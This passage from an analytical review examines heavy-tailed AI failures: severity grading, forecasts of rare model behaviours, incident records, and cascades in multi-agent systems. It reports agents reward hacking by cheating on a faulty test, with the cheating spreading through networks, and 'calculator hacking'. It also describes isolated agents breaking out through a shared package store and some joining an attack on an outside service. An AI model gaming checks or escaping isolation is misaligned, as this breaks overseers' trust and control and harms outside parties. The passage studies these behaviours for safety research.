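A simpler explanation is that b largely follows the cut-off. In the full results, all six models with a cut-off of 3 have values of b between 1.04 and 1.25, nine of the ten with a cut-off of 2.5 have values between 0.89 and 0.99, and the two with a cut-off of 0.5 have values near 0.6. Five of the six models with a cut-off of 3 have fewer than 10 billion weights, so the procedure tended to give small models both high cut-offs and steep slopes.

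The scores for small models are also doubtful. Phi-3.5-Mini, one of the smallest, appears to make fewer errors than DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the largest, which is hard to believe. On the first 4,000 questions, the second judge failed on all but 95 of Phi's answers.

The larger models mostly made fewer severe errors in absolute terms. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B had between 53,000 and 63,000 answers per million graded 3 or higher, compared with about 6,000 for Gemma-3-27B and Seed-OSS-36B. These results give little evidence that scaling makes severe errors more common, although the largest dense model had only 36 billion weights.

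### Predicting severe errors from easy questions

A reliable law for severity would let developers predict severe errors from mild ones. Wang tested this by fitting b to the errors on the two easiest levels and predicting how many answers on the two hardest levels would receive a 3 or higher. The predicted and actual counts had a rank correlation of 0.44, below the 0.75 Wang set in advance as the standard for success. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5, and the other 17 were too low.

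The slope averaged 0.92 on the easy questions and 0.96 on the hard ones, so it was not the problem. Hard questions produced more errors of every severity, and there was no way to tell from the easy questions how many more.

Severe errors also differed in kind. Failures to recall a fact made up 71% of the mildest errors that the human experts classified, but only 14% of the most severe. Fabrications rose from none of the mildest to 39% of the most severe. This pattern is partly a result of how Wang defined the grades, because the scale reserves its top two for fabrication. It is therefore weaker evidence against criticality, where large and small events have the same cause, as avalanches in a sandpile do.

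### Why grades cannot reveal a power law in harm

The error grades range only from 0.5 to 4, a factor of eight. Wang accepts that this range is too narrow to show how a tail behaves at very large sizes.

A second limitation would remain even if the scale had no upper end. Grades are ordinal, which means that they put errors in order without measuring the distance between them. Suppose the number of errors falls tenfold with each grade, so that b = 1. As with earthquake magnitude and energy, the tail of the harm then depends on how much more harm each grade represents:

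| Harm from one grade to the next | Distribution of harm |
|---|---|
| Rises by a fixed amount | Exponential |
| Rises about 3.2-fold | Power law with a = 2 |
| Rises tenfold | Power law with a = 1 |
| Rises a hundredfold | Power law with a = 1/2 |

If the number of errors falls by a factor of 10^b with each grade of severity and the harm rises by a factor of 10^k, the tail exponent of harm is b/k. The same grades are therefore compatible with a light tail, a heavy tail or an infinite mean, depending on k.

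The harm an error causes also depends on how people use the answer. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court. The same inventions in a quiz answer would get the same grade but probably harm nobody.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Other researchers measure how likely a model is to misbehave at all, without grading the severity of its errors. A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts before release, but users then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be.

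For each prompt they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This reveals more than a single answer does, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts and one that fails once in a billion will both usually look safe when tried once. They convert p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow

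share of prompts with a score above ψ ≈ C × e^(−κψ)

where C and κ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit these constants to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. If Q(n) is the value of p that one prompt in n exceeds, the formula implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/κ).

Suppose Q is e^(−20) for one prompt in 100, or about one failure in 500 million attempts, and e^(−10) for one in 1,000, or about one failure in 22,000 attempts. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast is e^(−5) for one prompt in 10,000, or about one failure in 150 attempts, and about one failure in 12 attempts for one prompt in 100,000. A model could thus easily pass a test of 1,000 prompts and still fail often on some prompts in use.

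Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with prompts that asked about dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, however, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Fitting a lognormal distribution to −ln p did worse. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

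These tests used prompts written by a language model, and drew the small and large sets from the same source. But Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

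They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance, because ten scores are a small sample. The second is that the tail may curve away from the straight line. The third, and the most worrying for safety, is that a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test but present in deployment, and scores on ordinary prompts may contain no information about it. In one of their experiments, adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

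Their remedy was to fine-tune the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to protect a password, but only about threefold on the toxic prompts. Such training also requires a large sample of the prompts the model will receive.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need by repeatedly asking the original model. They sample from a version of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, then reweight the results to recover the original model's probabilities. They found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

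They also predicted the worst case among unseen requests accurately, but this test was easier than it may sound because the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the measured set. They also split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

### The chance of a failure and the size of its harm

The result that Jones and colleagues describe as a power law concerns how the chance of failure varies across prompts, and doesn't directly measure how harmful the failures are. One model might fail once in a million attempts on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Both fail about once per million uses. The second model's risk is concentrated in very few prompts, so an attacker who finds one of them can make it fail every time. But a single failure may be equally harmful in both models.

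Conversely, every prompt could carry the same small risk p of failure, while the harm from each failure ranged from a wasted minute to a large financial loss. Even a perfect forecast of p would not show this variation in harm, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often models would misbehave, on a much larger scale. At OpenAI, they took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the predicted and actual rates for three releases of GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

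The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which occurred at a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The simulated environment differed from the real one in ways that mattered for this behaviour. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same from one model to the next, though they did better where rates changed substantially. None of these figures measures how much harm a case of misbehaviour caused.

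### Rare triggers in automated driving

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews studies on testing self-driving cars in which Åsljung and colleagues used extreme-value analysis to predict collisions from how close cars came to colliding in ordinary driving. The predictions agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a conventional statistical test. Like Jones and colleagues' method, this one uses a continuous measure of how close a system comes to failing, so it can forecast failures before any occur.

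The engineer Philip Koopman argues that the triggers of failures may themselves have a heavy tail. He raised the problem in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) gives the example of two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. Engineers test each car for a billion miles.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
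| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix what they saw | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The two cars look equally safe at the start, but testing can make only the first safer. Neither car's surprises follow a power law, because within each car every kind of surprise is equally common. A power law falls between the two cases. If the k-th most common kind occurs at a rate proportional to 1/k², and engineers fix every kind they see, ten times as much testing reduces the remaining risk by a factor of about 3.2. If the rate is proportional to 1/k^1.1, the same increase in testing removes only about a fifth of it.

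Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, conclude that if the distribution of unknown hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough of them before release may be too expensive. They also point out that changing the software during a test campaign can invalidate the miles already driven.

Whether the triggers have a heavy tail is still an open question. Koopman's 2018 slide has a question mark beside the term. In a more recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he still presents a heavy tail as an expectation, without claiming mathematical rigour. As practical evidence, he cites the industry's continued use of remote human assistants for situations that the cars cannot handle.

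Koopman's account resembles highly optimised tolerance because both predict failures in situations that were rare while the system was being developed. But he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that whenever a car without faulty equipment makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case, so no accident could be evidence against his claim that failures happen in rare situations.

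*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a shifted power law to deviations in the behaviour of human and automated drivers, with an average R² of about 0.97. The fit does not describe what triggers the deviations or any harm that results, and a high R² does not rule out other distributions.

### Harm in incident records

The most direct evidence would come from records of harm that AI systems have caused. No one appears to have made a sound power-law fit to such records, and the existing ones could not support one because AI incidents have no common unit of size, such as the megawatts used for blackouts.

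*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm. It applies versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to these ratings. Severity was most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms.

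A distribution can be concentrated without having a heavy tail. The ordinary one-dimensional Gini index is 0.5 for both an exponential distribution and a power law with a = 1.5. The ratings are also ordinal, like Wang's grades, and Giudici and colleagues warn that severity information in such collections is often noisy or missing. Only 314 of the incidents are classified under failures and limitations of AI systems, while 567 involve malicious actors, whose choices affect the harm as much as the system does.

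Selective reporting could distort the tail even if the harm from every incident were measured exactly. Suppose that harm s follows a power law with tail exponent a, and that the chance of an incident entering the database grows as s^r. The recorded incidents then have a tail exponent of a − r. With a = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the recorded exponent would be 1, so harm with a finite mean would appear to have an infinite one.

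Databases also differ in what they include. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor separates incidents from hazards that could lead to them. According to the paper, AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) counted 878 incidents in the AI Incident Database, all in the form of written reports, which need a lot of work before anyone can analyse them.

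The records rarely include how much people used the systems. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates. Researchers can still estimate the shape of the tail from the failures alone if conditions stay the same. But without usage data, they can't tell whether a record-breaking failure reflects a more fragile system or ten times as many users.

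Developers keep replacing models and changing the tools and instructions around them, and Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may not apply to the next. A collection of incidents that spans several years therefore pools many different systems, and this pooling can itself create a power-law tail. Analysing each system separately would avoid this problem, but would probably leave too few incidents per system to tell whether the mean harm is finite.

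## Failures that spread between models and through software

Incident records seldom show how one failure led to another. This is easier to study in systems built from many AI models, because one model's output becomes another's input and researchers can log every step. An avalanche in such a system is the set of all outputs that go wrong because of one original error.

If five agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) read each output, and each has a 10% chance of repeating an error in it, the branching parameter σ is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so errors soon die out. If that chance is above 20%, σ exceeds 1, and a single error can spread through most of the system.

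In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) examined 150 incidents in systems that combine language models with search, software tools and other components. They identified 23 kinds of failure, in five groups based on whether the failure began in retrieving documents, generating text, using tools, coordinating the steps or passing data between components. In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. In one example, a rebuilt search index returned many irrelevant documents, and the language model used them to write confident but wrong answers, while every component passed its own health checks.

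A theoretical paper, *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026), relates σ to how much a system reuses its own outputs as input. In its model, σ equals 1 minus the share of input from outside, so a system that takes a tenth of its input from outside has a σ of 0.9. Congestion adds another feedback, which can make the model collapse abruptly while σ is still below 1, so an operator who monitored only σ would miss this risk.

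### Coordination in groups of agents

The largest set of avalanche measurements comes from *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026). The study gave groups of 8 to 512 agents about 400 tasks in question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. Seven communication layouts, such as a chain or a star, determined which agents could exchange messages. All the agents in a group used the same model, which in most runs was the small GPT-4o-mini.

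An event is one recorded step in which an agent delegates part of a task, revises a claim, contradicts a claim or merges several claims into one. A cascade contains all the events that trace back to the same original claim. Venkatesh and Cui collected more than 1.5 million measurements of these kinds:

| What they counted | Density exponent | Tail exponent a | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a tree of delegated subtasks | 2.28 | 1.28 | 118 |
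| Revisions in a row | 2.41 | 1.41 | 74 |
| Agents contradicting the same claim | 2.16 | 1.16 | 83 |
| Claims merged in one step | 2.71 | 1.71 | 33 |
| All events in a cascade | 2.22 | 1.22 | 1,320 |

In every row, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted significantly better than a lognormal or a pure power law. But the power law covers a short range. For whole cascades, it runs from 8 events, where the fit begins, to the cut-off at 57. With that cut-off, the largest of the 123,400 cascades in the fit would typically have about 300 events, but the largest observed had 1,320. This is probably because the fit pools groups of very different sizes, which one curve cannot describe.

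Venkatesh and Cui say that coordination operates near criticality. At first sight, their results fit finite-size scaling. The exponents stabilize at about 64 agents. The largest cascade grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so it is about 34 times as large with 512 agents as with 8.

Venkatesh and Cui give a simpler explanation for the growth. The largest of n values drawn from a power law grows as n^(1/a), which gives an exponent of 0.82 when a is 1.22. They also gave larger groups more tasks, so those groups had more chances to produce a very large cascade. A fixed cut-off would have stopped this growth early, so the cut-off probably rises with group size too. Either criticality or the larger workload could explain that rise. A proper test would hold the workload per cascade constant and check whether the whole distributions coincide after rescaling.

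The exponents are evidence against a critical branching process, which has a density exponent of 1.5. They also depend on the task and on how the agents are connected, both of which should matter much less at a critical point. For delegation, the density exponent was 1.94 when densely connected agents planned and 2.64 when agents in a chain answered questions. Other combinations ranged from 1.82 to 3.07.

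Venkatesh and Cui attribute the heavy tail to reinforcement, because agents are more likely to take up a claim that has already attracted activity. Reinforcement can produce a heavy tail without a critical point. The effect was fairly weak in their data, where a claim with ten times as much activity was about 1.4 times as likely to attract more. In standard growth models, reinforcement produces a true power law only if attraction is proportional to past activity, so other causes probably contribute, such as differences in task depth.

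These cascades measure coordination, and a hard task may require a large one. Coordination has some connection with failure, since 68% of the runs with the most intense coordination failed. Venkatesh and Cui then asked agents to merge their claims whenever a cascade had branched much more than it had merged. The largest cascades shrank, and the success rate rose by 2% to 12% of its earlier value. But the extra merging may have helped directly, so the experiment does not show that smaller cascades caused the improvement.

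A power-law exponent can misleadingly suggest criticality, as it does on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed more than 19 million comments there in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). The number of comments per post has a density exponent of 2.22, the same as Venkatesh and Cui's cascades, though a lognormal or a power law with a cut-off fits better than a pure power law. They then compared the discussions with a critical branching process, in which a discussion four times as large should be twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook it was only about 15% deeper, because most agents replied to the original post and few replies set off long chains. The test clearly rules out critical branching for discussions with fewer than 100 comments, the only ones it covers.

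### Herding and runaway cascades

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown bands. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents acted one after another in separate "worlds", and each world kept its own running count of recommendations.

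For each of 13 models, the 1,440 agents in one world saw no counts, which gave a baseline for how appealing the songs were. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw the counts but the songs were listed in random order, which Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence. In eight more, the most recommended songs also came first, which they call strong influence.

The counts shifted recommendations away from the baseline in every model. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times the human one under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Parallel worlds with the same model and songs also produced different favourites. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices were a better predictor of later popularity than the baseline in all 13 models.

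Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half to see whether the cascades corrected themselves. In the human data, the later choices were closer to the baseline ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. In the model data, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. The cascades might still have corrected themselves in longer runs.

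The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, could sample as many as they liked, and saw a different page layout. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as far from it. More capable models were generally less susceptible, so the problem may shrink for simple choices like these as models improve.

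Herding is a poor match for self-organised criticality. Each recommendation makes the next one for the same song more likely, and the experiment found no reliable opposing force. Herding also produces no avalanches of varying size, because every agent can make at most four recommendations. Cascades change how the recommendations are divided among the songs, and an early accident can decide which song wins.

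### Cheating that spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied an actual failure, agents cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were to report a faulty test and not to write code just to satisfy it.

In one of the 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated, 64 that always submitted honest code, and 191 that were free to choose. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of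 the time.

On average, a cheater had about 4.5 neighbours that were free to choose. If each of them cheated with a probability of 44%, σ would be about 2. This is probably too high, because many agents had several cheating neighbours, and the calculation attributes the whole effect to each one. The rise from 11% to 30% gives a lower figure, growth by a factor of about 1.4 per round. But an agent that cheated in one round could cheat again in the next, so this factor is not a reliable estimate of σ either.

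In the first round, 11% of 191 agents cheated, or about 21, but only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat, so at least 15 must have had some other reason. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Cheating did spread in these networks, and σ was probably above 1 at first, but the published rates don't show how much of the cheating was copied and how much was a shared response to an impossible test.

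Vaid has not published the sizes of the individual cascades and plans to release the results for each agent later. Even those results may not show how cascade sizes are distributed, because there were only 12 planted cheats and the cascades they started overlapped with others. The outbreak was also limited to one task, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

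### Faults in software written by agents

An error can also spread through the code that agents write. Russo (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*. One agent rewrites a billing function and accidentally leaves out the last day of each period. A second agent is working on the same file. After it updates its copy, its own test fails, so it changes its code to leave out the last day too. Correcting the first agent's change no longer fixes the program, and a third agent can now inherit the error from the second.

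Russo treats two proposed changes as linked if they are open at the same time and modify a common file. A fault crosses each link with probability q. If k is the number of links a change has, then

σ = q × κ, where κ = (average of k² − average of k) / average of k

κ is the average number of further links available to a fault after it crosses one. It can exceed the average number of links per change when links are unevenly distributed, because faults tend to reach heavily linked changes. In a ring of ten changes, each has two links and κ is 1. If one large change instead shares a file with each of nine small ones, the average falls slightly, but κ rises to 4. In a large random network with the same distribution of links, faults can spread indefinitely once q exceeds 1/κ.

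Russo calculated this threshold from 33,105 changes that agents had submitted to 2,731 public software projects. Most projects had too few links to calculate one. The median threshold was 56% among the 472 projects that had one, but 13 busy projects, which together received 42.5% of all the changes, had thresholds below 5%. One coding product wrote almost all the changes in those 13. Many links ran through documentation or settings files, which may rarely transmit faults, but the thresholds of ten of the 13 projects stayed below 5% when Russo counted only links through code.

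With all the projects pooled, a change has 2.6 links on average, but κ is 107.6, so the threshold is 0.93%. By Russo's formula, the average cascade from a randomly chosen change is only about 1.03 changes at q = 0.5% and 1.7 at q = 0.9%, but it becomes infinite at the threshold. Most changes have few links, so most faults do not spread. A team that tracked the average damage per fault could therefore be close to the threshold without noticing. The pooled network is only an illustration, since faults in one project do not cross these links into another.

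At the threshold, the model predicts that the number of changes in a cascade follows the n^(−3/2) law of the critical branching process. That law requires finite variance, which for a fixed q means the average of k³ must be finite. This is doubtful, because Russo estimates a tail exponent of about 1.1 for the number of links, and with an exponent that low even the average of k² would grow without limit as projects got larger. The estimate is very uncertain, however, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.9.

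The project records contain opportunities for faults to spread but no observed cascades, so they could not test the predicted law or show whether any project was above its threshold. Russo tried to measure q by inserting faults into 20 pairs of linked changes. None produced a usable measurement, mostly because there was nowhere suitable to insert the fault or the two changes could not be combined. The method also had a more basic flaw because it replayed old changes, and a recorded change cannot react to a new fault as the second agent does in the billing example.

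The links also don't reflect the order of events. A fault cannot spread from one change to another that closed before the first opened, even if both are linked to a third. The most heavily linked change had 731 links over the seven months, though no project ever had more than 139 changes open at once. Failures could also rise sharply because agents submit changes faster than people can review them. Russo proposes comparing projects with similar review capacity but different patterns of links. If faults spread through links, failures in these projects should start to rise at different levels of activity.

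### What moves these systems toward their thresholds

The researchers set most of the conditions that determine σ in these experiments, and small design choices had large effects. When the honest agents in Vaid's networks posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, likewise found that a brief warning made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's smaller tests, so σ for that kind of cheating would be about 0 in a network of only Opus 5.5 agents.

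Agents can create new connections that designers do not control. Russo describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on an outside service. New connections can raise σ without anyone intending it, but they do not bring a system to σ = 1 and hold it there.

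Growth may have a similar effect on software projects. Among projects with a threshold, the median threshold was 19% for those with at least 30 changes and 7.5% for those with at least 100. If q stays the same, a growing project could therefore drift toward and past its threshold, and Russo's model includes no mechanism to bring it back.

People could supply the missing feedback, as engineers do in the power-grid model, by adding agents while things go well and removing some after a large failure. Russo suggests a more deliberate rule, which would admit new changes only while κ stays below 1/q, with q estimated. A team under pressure to work quickly might let κ rise almost to this limit, keeping its project just below the critical point. If the true q were 10% higher than the estimate, σ could then reach 1.1. Limiting κ to half of the estimated 1/q would keep σ below 1 unless the true q were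 at least twice the estimate.
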